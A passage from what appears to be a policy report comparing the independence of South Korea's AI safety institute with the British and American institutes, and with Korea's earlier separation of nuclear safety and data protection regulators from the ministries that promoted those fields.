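At its November 2026 session, the council also adopted a framework for all future AI legislation. Ha said that members of the current National Assembly had introduced 477 AI bills, at more than four times the monthly rate of the previous Assembly. Overlapping laws would be a problem for companies and for the people the laws protect, so some coordination makes sense.

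The framework sorts AI laws into four fields: development, use across industries, safety and trust, and the prevention of misuse. 박 reported that it also sets four directions for new legislation, which should centre on the Basic Act, fill the gaps in defence and security, be predictable for businesses, and provide for an immediate response when AI causes harm. Ministries should consider amending the Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a new one.

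Supporters of stricter rules can cite the last direction and the field for safety and trust. Under the framework, the privacy commission can still seek changes to the data protection law, because that is an existing law. The framework also cannot bind the National Assembly, whose members can propose any bill.

The main effect is that the science ministry will write the first draft of many new duties for AI companies, because the Basic Act, which it administers, is now at the centre of AI law. Article 5 of the Act already required other AI laws to fit its purposes, which include competitiveness as well as the protection of rights. Another ministry that wants tougher rules for its own sector can still amend its own law, but it now has to show that the change is consistent with an Act administered by the science ministry, whose minister outranks nearly all the others.

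A separate AI regulator would be difficult to create because it would normally take either a new law, which the framework treats as a last resort, or an amendment to the Basic Act that removes powers from the science ministry. The government would probably ask that ministry to draft the amendment.

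## Where the United Kingdom and the United States place their institutes

A Korean official could defend the science ministry's control of AI safety by pointing to Britain and the United States, which set up the first AI safety institutes. Both also placed their institutes inside departments that promote AI, and neither passed a law specifically for its institute. Both governments reorganized their institutes in 2026, so comparisons from before that summer are out of date.

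### The British institute and its department

The UK's AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, according to the OECD policy database entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). In its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers argued that developers test their own models to no common standard, and that only governments can run tests that bear on national security because these require very sensitive knowledge. The aim was "publicly accountable evaluations". On this view, it helps to have the institute inside government because ministers answer to Parliament for its work.

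Until July 2026 the AI Security Institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and described itself as a research organisation within it. DSIT resembled the Korean science ministry in many ways, and its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 aimed to build one of the world's biggest clusters of AI innovation. But DSIT ran the institute directly, without a laboratory like ETRI in between, and Britain has no general AI law for it to enforce.

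The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a statement to Parliament (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, tied the change to the government's growth plan and argued that the plan could not succeed unless the government dealt with AI's risks. The institute was to focus on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised a new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*.

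The renaming matters for independence because ministers changed the institute's name and remit by announcement, without a vote in Parliament. A Korean minister could redirect the safety institute's work almost as easily, but could not remove the institute from the Basic Act.

### Britain's reorganisation of 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished DSIT the next day. Civil Service World reported in *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) that DSIT's science work went to an enlarged business department and its digital work to the culture department. AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government, according to 陈小美 in *上任第二天，英国新首相裁掉了科技部* (2026). The institute probably went there too, because the Cabinet Office has since issued the main announcements about it.

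The journalist James Ball described the result as responsibility scattered across government (*Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, 2026). Technology companies complained that it would be harder to coordinate AI policy. Scattering has a benefit for independence, because no single minister now controls research funding, digital policy and AI strategy together. South Korea did the opposite in 2025 when it raised its science minister to deputy prime minister.

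The benefit is limited because one body near the top of government still handles both growth and safety. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in October that an AI Taskforce under the former science minister Lord Vallance was leading the wider work on both AI's potential for growth and its risks. The taskforce reports directly to the prime minister, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). The Cabinet Office and the business department jointly published the speech he gave the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), so the business department has kept some part in AI policy.

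### Who runs the British institute

No statute sets out how the government chooses the head of Britain's AI Security Institute or protects that person from dismissal. In early 2026 the institute had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to the *AI Security Institute* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. An interim head is in a weaker position than Kim Myung-joo, who directs the Korean institute for a fixed term.

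Jade Leung's career shows how closely the British institute is tied to the centre of government. Until the end of September 2026 she was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. When she stepped back from both posts for personal reasons, Narayan thanked her for building up the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages data centres. She then became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

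The Korean equivalent would be Kim serving as the president's AI secretary while running the safety institute. Leung was helping to attract AI investment while also helping to run the body that tests the investors' models. There is no sign that her two jobs affected a test result, and an adviser who knows the test results well can give a prime minister better advice.

Closeness to government also lets the institute write directly to the prime minister. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham a four-page letter, which his office published the next day. A warning from Kim would have to pass through ETRI, the research council and the science ministry before it reached the president. However, the decision to publish the British letter was the prime minister's.

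### What Britain publishes and who enforces its laws

The British institute publishes regularly, though no law requires it to. In December 2025 it reported that AI systems were outperforming researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work. In late 2024 the British and American institutes also published reports on their joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both reports named the model and its developer, which the Korean institute has rarely done.

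The institute can publish such work only if companies voluntarily give it access to their models. Narayan said in October that the government had worked with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, and that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Because a minister has to negotiate this access, partly with another government, the institute could lose it, and the minister has a reason to keep the companies happy.

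The institute has no power to punish a company. Other bodies enforce the laws that apply to AI. They include the data protection authority, the communications regulator Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority, and the financial and medicines regulators. Each works under its own legislation, so if the institute found that a developer had misused personal data, the data protection authority would decide what to do, not the AI minister.

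Separate regulators can come under pressure to promote growth too. In January 2025 the British government replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority with a former head of Amazon's British business because it wanted the authority to do more for growth. The authority kept its legal powers, but every other regulator could see what the government wanted.

### The argument over a British statute

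Kyle promised in November 2024 to legislate and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public body that ministers do not run day to day. Two years later the government had not done so. Narayan's statement in October 2026 covered cyber defence, plans for responding to incidents with AI agents and possible additions to a cyber security bill already before Parliament, but did not mention a statute for the institute.

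Members of Parliament have pushed harder. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises the institute's work but stresses that it "is not a regulator". The report lists three things that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It identifies ten gaps in British safety policy, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and of a power to halt their deployment, and makes recommendations on each. There has been little public campaigning for a statutory institute. A petition for one in May 2025 had 15 signatures at an early count, according to Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025).

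The case against compelling access is similar to Kim's defence of the Korean institute. The committee itself credits voluntary cooperation with making the institute's work possible, and notes that most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies outside Britain's legal reach. A developer that disliked a British law could release its model in Britain later than elsewhere, or not at all. The American government might also object, since protecting its companies from foreign regulation is part of CAISI's mission. These are good reasons to draft a power of access carefully, but weaker reasons to have none, because voluntary testing can miss the riskiest models in Britain as easily as in Korea.

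A power of access would not in itself make the UK institute independent, because Parliament could give the power to a minister and leave the institute inside the Cabinet Office. Similarly, South Korea's Basic Act provides for the safety institute but leaves it as a unit of ETRI. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide what risk is acceptable, which would make a minister responsible for those decisions, as in Korea.

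### The American centre

The US AI Safety Institute began under President Biden inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST develops measurement methods and voluntary standards and does not regulate AI companies. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been presented as national security and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, according to a copy of his statement on Longterm Wiki.

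The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". This report uses the older abbreviation, CAISI, for both names.

CAISI's official mission mixes testing with promotion more openly than the Korean institute's does. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is the industry's main point of contact in the government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. It must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help ensure American dominance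 of international standards. The Korean institute's mission mentions Korean companies' competitiveness and expansion abroad, but not a duty to oppose other countries' rules.

The organisations above CAISI also promote AI. Helping American business is a core task of the Department of Commerce, and NIST (2026) announced in August that it had joined the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up AI innovation.

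The secretary can also change the terms on which CAISI works. When NIST announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, it said it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect the secretary's directives and the president's AI plan. The Korean ministry may well have similar influence over its institute's agreements, but NIST has publicly acknowledged the secretary's influence.

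### Three heads in one year

CAISI had three heads in 2026. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who had come from Purdue University that same month to direct NIST, then became acting head of CAISI and now runs both.

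The White House has become more involved with the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy chief, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Department of Commerce.

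In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration, or industry allies within it, could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others thought the change might bring CAISI more influence and money. The disagreement over Bae's rank in Korea is the same, because closeness to power can help an evaluator be heard but also make it easier to silence.

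The risk looks larger in the American case. The centre has no permanent head who could resist an instruction, and the reporting line is informal, so Congress would have difficulty finding out who had given one. The anonymous officials described the arrangement but did not say that anyone had changed a finding.

### Chinese models and American ones

CAISI publishes detailed evaluations of Chinese models. NIST lists assessments of several DeepSeek models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. 김 reported that CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 could help with cyberattacks, whether it posed biological risks and whether users could bypass its safeguards. The model came out on 16 June, and CAISI finished the evaluation in July.

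The centre has published much less about American models since its 2025 relaunch, although it has agreements to test them. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why it had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain systems performed. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but NIST's list includes the assessment of GLM-5.3, a model released on 14 August, and a paper on preparing for AI incidents published under the centre's newest name. The centre has therefore either kept publishing some of its research or resumed publishing after a pause.

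The pattern looks like what critics fear in Korea, an evaluator that criticises foreign models but keeps quiet about domestic ones. An innocent explanation is that Chinese companies often release their models' weights, so CAISI can download and test them without permission, while American companies usually share unreleased models in confidence. The Korean institute faces the same asymmetry, with Korean companies sharing their models in confidence.

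The joint reports of late 2024 show that results on American models can be published. But CAISI's mission now includes assessing "adversary" systems and the state of international competition, which gives the centre a political reason to publish unfavourable results about Chinese models especially. Those results may be accurate, but a buyer in a third country cannot compare them with equally detailed reports on American products.

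Kim told ZDNet Korea in October 2026 that if the United States and China needed evaluations by a third country, Korea would be willing to provide them. In August he had told the British that Korea would work closely with them on a joint international testing system. He also believes Korea must be able to build frontier models itself to take part. That may be right technically, but a country that sells its own frontier models has a stake in how its rivals' models score, and its evaluator would need visible protection from the ministry that funds those models.

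### CAISI and the September accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary AI safety accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

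CAISI has no announced role in checking whether the companies keep their promises. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

The centre does have a role in a separate voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished this framework, but it did not publish the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later confirmed that the text was still secret. These reports do not show whether CAISI can refuse to clear a model, or whether anyone has to consider its objections.

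### Staff and money

The main comparison of the three bodies comes from the office of Lee Jeong-heon, the Korean lawmaker who obtained the safety institute's figures in September 2026. According to 김, his data showed that the British institute had about 200 staff and a budget of about 121.6 billion won. The American institute had 34 staff, with plans for 80, and a budget of 23.2 billion won. Japan's had 31 staff, with plans for 60 by the end of the year, and had raised its budget above 80 billion won. Korea's budget was the smallest of the four, at 8.9 billion won.

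Other sources support the British figures. The institute reports more than 100 technical staff, as 김 did, and Narayan's statement gave the same number. The British budget of 121.6 billion won is roughly 81 million dollars at about 1,500 won to the dollar. The Associated Press reported that CAISI's 10 million dollars a year is about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of about 80 million dollars.

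Lee's figure for CAISI's budget, 23.2 billion won (about 15 million dollars), is about 50 percent higher than the Associated Press figure. One total may include money from elsewhere in NIST or from a different year, but neither source includes its calculation. CAISI's budget is 2.6 times the Korean institute's by Lee's figure but only about 1.7 times by the Associated Press figure. The staff figure of 34 is also uncertain, since CAISI has lost people during 2026.

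The British institute has about 14 times the Korean budget. It also has priority access to national computing resources worth 1.5 billion pounds, while the Korean institute uses five servers. Its lead comes partly from ministers' decisions and partly from the many AI researchers in the British labour market, neither of which is a form of independence. But money makes some kinds of pressure less effective. An evaluator with 100 specialists can start a test that nobody asked for, while a team of six will struggle to do more than the tests on the ministry's list.

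The United States is wealthy, has political support for AI and is home to the strongest AI companies, but its institute, CAISI, is one of the smaller ones. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Korea's shortage of evaluators could therefore be due more to the low priority governments in general give safety than to the safety institute's place inside ETRI.

### The five tests in three countries

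The table below scores the three bodies on the five tests of independence. "Strong" would mean that the law protects the body, "partial" that a rule or established practice gives it some protection, and "weak" that the government or the host organisation can largely decide as it likes. The last row covers enforcement, which is separate from the evaluator's independence.

| Test | South Korea | United Kingdom | United States |
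|---|---|---|---|
| Separate legal status | Weak: a unit of ETRI, although the Basic Act provides for it | Weak: part of the government, without a statute | Weak: a centre within NIST that the Commerce Secretary can reshape |
| Appointment and dismissal of the head | Partial: a fixed three-year term, but probably no protection in statute | Weak: the government chooses, and no law sets a term | Weak: one director lasted days, and NIST's director is acting head |
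| Budget and staff | Weak: ETRI employs the staff, and the ministry decides how much to request | Weak: ministers decide, though they have been generous | Weak: the Department of Commerce and NIST decide, and the centre is small |
| Instructions | Weak: the ministry sets much of the work | Weak: no legal barrier to instructions from ministers | Weak: directives from the secretary and an informal line to the White House |
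| Publication | Partial: fuller results since June 2026, but companies can refuse | Partial: regular reports, but no duty to publish | Weak: detailed reports on Chinese models, few on American ones |
| Who enforces binding rules on AI | The science ministry, under the Basic Act; the privacy commission and others under their own laws | Separate regulators, under existing laws; no general AI law | Federal agencies and the states, under various laws; no general federal AI law |

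None of the three bodies scores "strong" on any test, though South Korea's does slightly better than the other two. This result depends heavily on Kim's fixed term, which is probably set by contract and could offer less protection than it appears to. If the first two tests counted only statutory protections, South Korea would lose its one advantage over Britain.

The table also measures formal protection more than behaviour. In practice the British institute is probably the most independent of the three, because it has the staff to choose its own tests and has published under several governments. But a future prime minister could end that independence without asking Parliament. Such a change can happen quickly, as it did in the United States, where CAISI has the same legal basis now as when it was still publishing results on American models.

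### Is South Korea an outlier?

Like South Korea, Britain and the United States place the institutes that evaluate AI under ministries that promote it. Critics who object to this arrangement in South Korea would have to object to it in the other two countries too. Officials in Seoul can fairly reply that they copied common practice, since they studied the British and American institutes in 2024 before opening their own.

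The Korean arrangement is unusual in two ways. Its institute is housed in ETRI, which builds AI and joined a team competing in the sovereign model project, whereas the American institute is part of NIST, which sets standards, and the British institute answers to ministers. The Korean ministry also pays directly for models that its institute tests. The British government has less of a stake in its institute's test results because most of the models tested come from American companies, but ministers want those companies to invest, so the pressure is weaker but still present.

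South Korea differs most from the other two countries in enforcement. A test by its safety institute could lead to a case under the Basic Act, which would be decided by the ministry that oversees the institute. If the company belonged to the sovereign model project, the same ministry would have funded the model, overseen the tester and judged the developer. Neither the British Cabinet Office nor the US Department of Commerce has a general power to judge AI companies.

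The British and American departments avoid a conflict of interest between promoting and regulating AI mainly because they have no general AI law to enforce. Their systems are not better at controlling AI, since the risks that Korea's ministry regulates mostly have no enforcer in either country. If the British institute found that a model could help to make a biological weapon, and the developer released it anyway, the government would have to rely on persuasion. Korea's ministry has a conflict of interest, but it can at least require the largest developers to manage their risks, although the fines are small and the threshold is high.

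The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration combines testing with enforcement. It crash-tests cars, publishes the results and writes the national safety standards, and it is part of the Department of Transportation, which has its own interest in the motor industry. The Korean ministry differs because it also pays for the development of some of the products it would have to judge, and because most of its tests remain private. These differences are a bigger problem than combining testing with enforcement.

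The European Union's arrangement is closer to the Korean ministry's than Britain's or the United States' is, because it also gives binding powers over AI to a body that promotes the technology. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, and the Commission department that houses it also funds AI infrastructure and research. But the Commission shares enforcement with national authorities in the member states, while Korea's Basic Act leaves most of it to one minister.

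If the UK Parliament follows its committee's recommendation and gives the government powers to inspect AI models and halt their deployment, Britain will have to decide who should hold those powers. Giving them to the AI minister would bring the British arrangement much closer to South Korea's, while using an existing or new regulator would follow the approach Britain already takes to data protection and competition.

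## Two Korean regulators that were separated from promoting ministries

Britain and the United States have no AI safety body that the law protects from the government, but South Korea has such bodies in other fields. In 2011 it took nuclear safety away from the ministry responsible for science, and in 2020 it moved data protection powers from several ministries to the privacy commission. None of the works cited below on these reforms applies them to AI, so the comparison is this report's own.

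### Nuclear safety inside the science ministry

One ministry handled both nuclear research and nuclear regulation in South Korea for more than four decades. *韓国における原子力規制組織の再編過程* (安善姫, 2014), a study from Doshisha University in Japan, traces the arrangement to 1967, when a new science agency took on both jobs. By 2011 its successor, the Ministry of Education, Science and Technology, wrote the national plan for promoting nuclear energy and also licensed and inspected reactors.

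The conflict of interest was limited because the industry ministry, not the regulator, ran the power stations. Ryu (2012), in *Nuclear Regulatory Organization Changes in Korea*, wrote that the regulation of the plants themselves was not disputed. The controversy was about the regulator also promoting nuclear energy through research. Ryu worked at the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS), a public body that did most of the technical work of regulation.

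International rules required more separation than this. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which South Korea joined in 1996, requires governments to keep the regulator's functions effectively separate from those of bodies that promote or use nuclear energy. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety standards also require a regulator to have enough authority, staff and money to make its own judgements. The IAEA and some Korean academics had raised the problem since the mid-1990s, but according to 安 the public took little interest and successive governments did not change the system.

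### 110 days after Fukushima

Members of the National Assembly introduced three bills to reform nuclear regulation between July 2009 and March 2010, and all three stalled. In February 2011 the ministry put promotion and safety into different bureaus, which 安 interprets as a way to prevent the creation of a separate regulator.

The Fukushima accident began on 11 March. In a survey by a Korean energy research institute, support for nuclear power fell from 42% before the accident to 17% after it, while opposition rose from 19% to 59%. The governing party then lost two closely watched by-elections in April and faced parliamentary and presidential elections in 2012. The president ordered the cabinet to set up a new regulator, and the Assembly passed the law on 29 June, 110 days after the accident, with 189 votes in favour and two abstentions.

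The ministry eventually asked for more independence than the original bills had proposed. Its nuclear safety chief told an Assembly subcommittee that IAEA reviewers were coming in July, and that a favorable review would help South Korea sell reactors abroad. The bills would have placed the new body under the prime minister, but the final law placed it under the president.

The reviewers arrived two weeks after the vote. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Report to the Republic of Korea* (2011) found no evidence that the ministry's double role had weakened its focus on safety, but concluded that the arrangement did not meet the IAEA's requirements. South Korea separated its nuclear regulator without proof that the old structure had caused harm. There is also no proof that the current structure for AI has caused harm.

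The verdict may have been too favorable. According to The Korea Herald, it emerged in November 2012 that the state-owned operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, had unknowingly installed 7,682 substandard parts from fraudulent suppliers since 2003. The old regulator was in charge for most of that period. The case shows that a clean review can miss a serious problem, though it doesn't show that the ministry's promotion role made it lax.

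### The nuclear commission and the plan of 2013

The Nuclear Safety and Security Commission opened on 26 October 2011. The original *Act on the Establishment and Operation of the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission* (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2011) gave members three-year terms, renewable once, and allowed their dismissal only on a few grounds, such as illness or a breach of duty. It barred anyone who had worked for the nuclear industry in the previous three years from membership. The prime minister can normally cancel an agency's decision, but not the commission's decisions on licences.

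The new regulator nearly lost its independence within 18 months. In January 2013, Park Geun-hye's presidential transition team proposed moving it into a new ministry for science and ICT, the direct predecessor of today's science ministry. Park's aides argued that the commission was so isolated that few officials would want to work there, and that it had not supervised nuclear plants efficiently, according to The Korea Times' *Belittling nuclear safety* (2013).

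Both complaints had some basis. Ryu had also warned that a small, separate agency would struggle to recruit officials. In 2012, malfunctions shut down reactors seven times, and the head of the Kori 1 plant tried to hide a loss of power. But moving the commission back would have recreated the old conflict. Suh Kune-yull, a nuclear engineer at Seoul National University, told The Korea Herald that the same minister would want both to speed up development and to slow it down for inspection. In a survey of 2,005 scientists, 72% wanted the commission to stay independent.

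The opposition and some members of Park's own party resisted, and in March 2013 the two sides agreed to place the commission under the prime minister. The chair dropped from ministerial to vice-ministerial rank. However, the same amendment let the Assembly recommend four of the nine members, according to the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission's translation of the amended Act. Under the original law, the executive had made every nomination.

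安 argues that a vice-minister cannot regulate effectively when a full minister makes the final decisions on promotion. But the IAEA's *Extended Follow-up Report to the Republic of Korea*, based on a visit in December 2014, found that the move had not changed the commission's functions and that the chair took no directions from the prime minister on safety. The IAEA's view is convincing for licensing, where the law protects each decision, while 安's concern applies better to disputes over budgets and new laws, where rank matters. The gap in rank has widened since the science minister became a deputy prime minister.

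安 argues that politicians accept an independent regulator when an election is near and the public is alarmed, but prefer one they can control at the start of a new government. The theory rests on only two decisions, but it is discouraging for an independent AI regulator, because the next Assembly election is not due until April 2028 and no AI accident has alarmed Koreans as Fukushima did.

### What changed in practice

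The clearest gain was in staff. The ministry had 49 people working on nuclear regulation, and by the end of 2014 the commission's secretariat had 141. KINS grew much less, from 424 to 443.

In December 2025 the commission also fined the state-owned Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power 10.45 billion won (about 7 million dollars) for breaches that included replacing a valve without approval and using substandard anchors at six reactors, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Nuclear Safety Committee Imposes 10.45 Billion Won Fine on KHNP* (2025). That is almost 350 times the maximum fine under the Basic Act. Separation alone would not raise that maximum.

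The commission also became more open. Its meetings are public by law, with limited exceptions, and since 2016 it has had to publish a word-for-word record, normally before the next meeting. Outsiders can therefore read who argued for what, which they cannot do when the science ministry decides whether a product is high-impact AI.

Decisions became slower, as the commission told the IAEA. The IAEA's example was the Wolsong 1 reactor, whose licence renewal had been pending since 2009. That delay started two years before the commission existed, so separation cannot be the only cause. Later cases have also taken years. According to the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission (2026), the operator filed its safety assessment for Kori 3 and 4 in September 2022, and the commission approved their continued operation in October 2026, after both reactors' design lives had ended.

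Appointments remained political after the separation. One later chair, Kang Jungmin, came from the NRDC, an American environmental group. Supporters of nuclear power complained that the law excluded people from the industry but not its opponents. The Asia Business Daily's *Securing the Independence of the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission*, an opinion article, argued that anti-nuclear activists should also be barred and that independence requires expertise. By 2022 lawmakers had proposed bills to add expertise to the criteria for members, The Asia Business Daily reported. An AI commission would probably face the same argument over whether to bar critics of AI.

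A government can also weaken a regulator without breaking any rule by being slow to fill vacancies. The Nuclear Safety and Security Commission has nine seats, but only six were filled when it voted in November 2025 to let the Kori 2 reactor, shut down since April 2023, operate again, according to the minutes of the meeting, *제224회 원자력안전위원회 의사록* (2025). The law requires a majority of the members in office, so four votes were enough.

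The IAEA (2024) again described the regulator as independent but asked it to strengthen its management procedures. The IAEA conducts these reviews at the government's invitation and measures the regulatory system against published standards. No outside body reviews South Korea's supervision of AI in this way.

### Data protection before and after 2020

The privacy commission was at first almost the reverse of the nuclear regulator, because it had independent members but little power. The Personal Information Protection Act created it in 2011 as a deliberative body under the president. The Assembly and the chief justice each chose a third of its members, but the interior ministry, the communications regulator and the financial regulator held the enforcement powers. The interior ministry also ran some of the country's largest stores of personal data, so its conflict of interest came more from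 policing the state, including itself, than from promoting an industry.

On 5 August 2020 the commission became a central government agency under the prime minister, with control of its own organisation, personnel and budget. The Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission Officially Launched as Ministerial-Level Agency on the 5th* described the change as uniting the scattered functions. Like the nuclear commission, it moved from the president to the prime minister, but it became stronger because it gained legal powers and kept ministerial rank.

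The European Union had a part in this. EU law lets companies send personal data freely to a country if the European Commission decides that its protection is adequate, and one factor the Commission examines is whether the country has an independent authority. The two sides had been in talks since 2017, and the Commission called the 2020 reform a major step in them and stressed the need for an independent authority with effective powers. It started the formal procedure in June 2021, and the European Commission (2022) found Korean protection adequate.

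The decision leaves out personal credit information held by companies that the financial regulator supervises, an area that the privacy commission did not fully take over. Korean companies therefore benefited from free transfers largely where the independent regulator was in charge.

The EU was only one reason for the reform, which came in a package of three data laws. The package also let companies use pseudonymised data (records with identifying details replaced) for purposes such as research and statistics without each person's consent. Industry wanted this change, which did not require a stronger regulator, so the talks with Europe probably help explain why the package included one. The Assembly passed the package in January 2020, three months before an election, which fits 安's theory, although data protection was not the main campaign issue.

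In 2022 the privacy commission fined Google and Meta a total of about 100 billion won. In August 2025 it fined SK Telecom about 134.8 billion won over a leak of subscribers' data, the same month the company's team began work on the sovereign model project. The case concerned a telephone network, not an AI model, but it shows that a separate regulator can penalise a company while the science ministry is backing it.

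The commission is separate from the ministries, but the government still gave it a promotional task alongside its regulatory work. The Asia Business Daily's *1st Anniversary Press Conference of the Personal Information Protection Commission* lists wider use of pseudonymised data among the commission's first-year achievements.

### The five tests before and after

The table uses the same scale as the comparison with Britain and the United States. Its pre-2020 data protection scores reflect both an advisory commission and the ministries that enforced the law.

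| Test | Nuclear safety before 2011 | Nuclear commission now | Data protection before 2020 | Privacy commission now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate legal status | Weak: a bureau of the ministry, though KINS was a separate body | Strong: an agency with its own Act | Partial: a commission in law, but ministries enforced | Strong: a central agency |
| Appointment and dismissal of the head | Weak: the minister was in charge | Strong on dismissal, partial on appointment: the president picks the chair | Partial: fixed terms for the commission, ministers in charge of enforcement | Strong on dismissal, partial on appointment: the president picks the chair |
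| Budget and staff | Weak: the ministry decided | Partial: it plans its own budget, but the government and the Assembly set the total | Weak: the commission lacked control of either | Partial: it runs its own budget and staff within the total it receives |
| Instructions | Weak: officials answered to the minister | Strong: the prime minister cannot cancel licensing decisions | Weak for the enforcing ministries | Strong: the prime minister cannot direct investigations |
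| Publication | Weak: the ministry decided | Strong: open meetings and full minutes | Weak: each ministry decided on its own cases | Partial: it reports to the Assembly and can publish sanctions |

Both reforms improved every score, and the safety institute's scores today are close to those in the two "before" columns. Appointment of the head and control of money improved least. A determined government can still use both to influence a legally independent body, by choosing its chair or holding down its budget.

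### Where the comparison with AI holds

The nuclear case most resembles the AI case in the relationship between KINS and its ministry. The IAEA's 2011 team observed that KINS had the expertise while the ministry had the legal authority, much as the safety institute tests models and the science ministry enforces the Basic Act. When the Assembly created the nuclear commission, it also gave the commission supervision of KINS. If it had moved only licensing, the new regulator would have relied for its evidence on an institute that answered to a ministry with a promotional role. An AI reform that took enforcement from the science ministry but left the safety institute inside ETRI would have the same defect.

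KINS also has its own founding law, the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission's *Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety Act*, which lists its tasks. The prime minister cannot overrule the commission on certain matters, including appointments to KINS's leadership. An evaluator can therefore closely support a regulator and still have its own legal status, which the safety institute lacks.

But the nuclear reform moved an evaluator that was already fully staffed. KINS had more than 400 staff in 2011, while the safety institute has six people testing models.

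Personal ties would also remain after a reform. Ryu worried about a "culture of complicity" in the nuclear community and wanted the regulator's staff to separate from promotion emotionally as well as legally. Many of the safety institute's first staff came from ETRI, and the pool of Korean specialists in large models is small. A three-year ban on people from the industry, like the nuclear commission's, would have stopped both Bae and Ha from joining an AI commission straight from their companies, but it would also exclude many of the people who best understand the models.

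### Where the comparison fails

The nuclear commission supervises very few sites. In 2024 South Korea had 26 working reactors at five locations, all run by one company, and the commission keeps offices next to them. It can also license reactors, so an operator that withholds evidence cannot run its plant. By contrast, thousands of firms develop or use AI, and most don't need permission to do so. The privacy commission is a better guide for AI oversight because it also covers firms in every sector without licensing them and acts mostly after something has gone wrong.

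AI also changes much faster than nuclear power. The sovereign model project changes its targets every six months, while the commission needed about four years to decide on two reactors from the 1980s. At that pace, decisions about AI models would be obsolete before they were made. But the delay came more from licensing than from independence, and the Basic Act does not require models to be licensed. A separate body enforcing the present Act would not have to delay any launch.

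Nuclear technology is not entirely settled either. Existing safety rules assume large light-water reactors, and in February 2026 the commission gave itself until 2030 to write rules for small modular reactors, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Nuclear Safety Commission to Establish SMR Regulatory Framework by 2030* (2026). In May the cabinet approved an amendment that provides for preliminary reviews, to reduce uncertainty for developers of the new reactors, as The Asia Business Daily's *SMR Development to Accelerate* (2026) reported. An independent regulator can adapt to new technology and help industry, but four years would be a very long time to wait for rules on AI.

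The largest difference is the lack of outside pressure. In nuclear regulation the pressure came from a treaty, and in data protection it came from a valuable trade benefit, but no treaty or trade agreement requires South Korea to separate AI regulation from AI promotion. The two cases also suggest that the kind of pressure matters. The nuclear treaty achieved little for 15 years, until an accident frightened the public. The talks with the EU, which offered Korean companies something they wanted, led to a new authority in about three and a half years.

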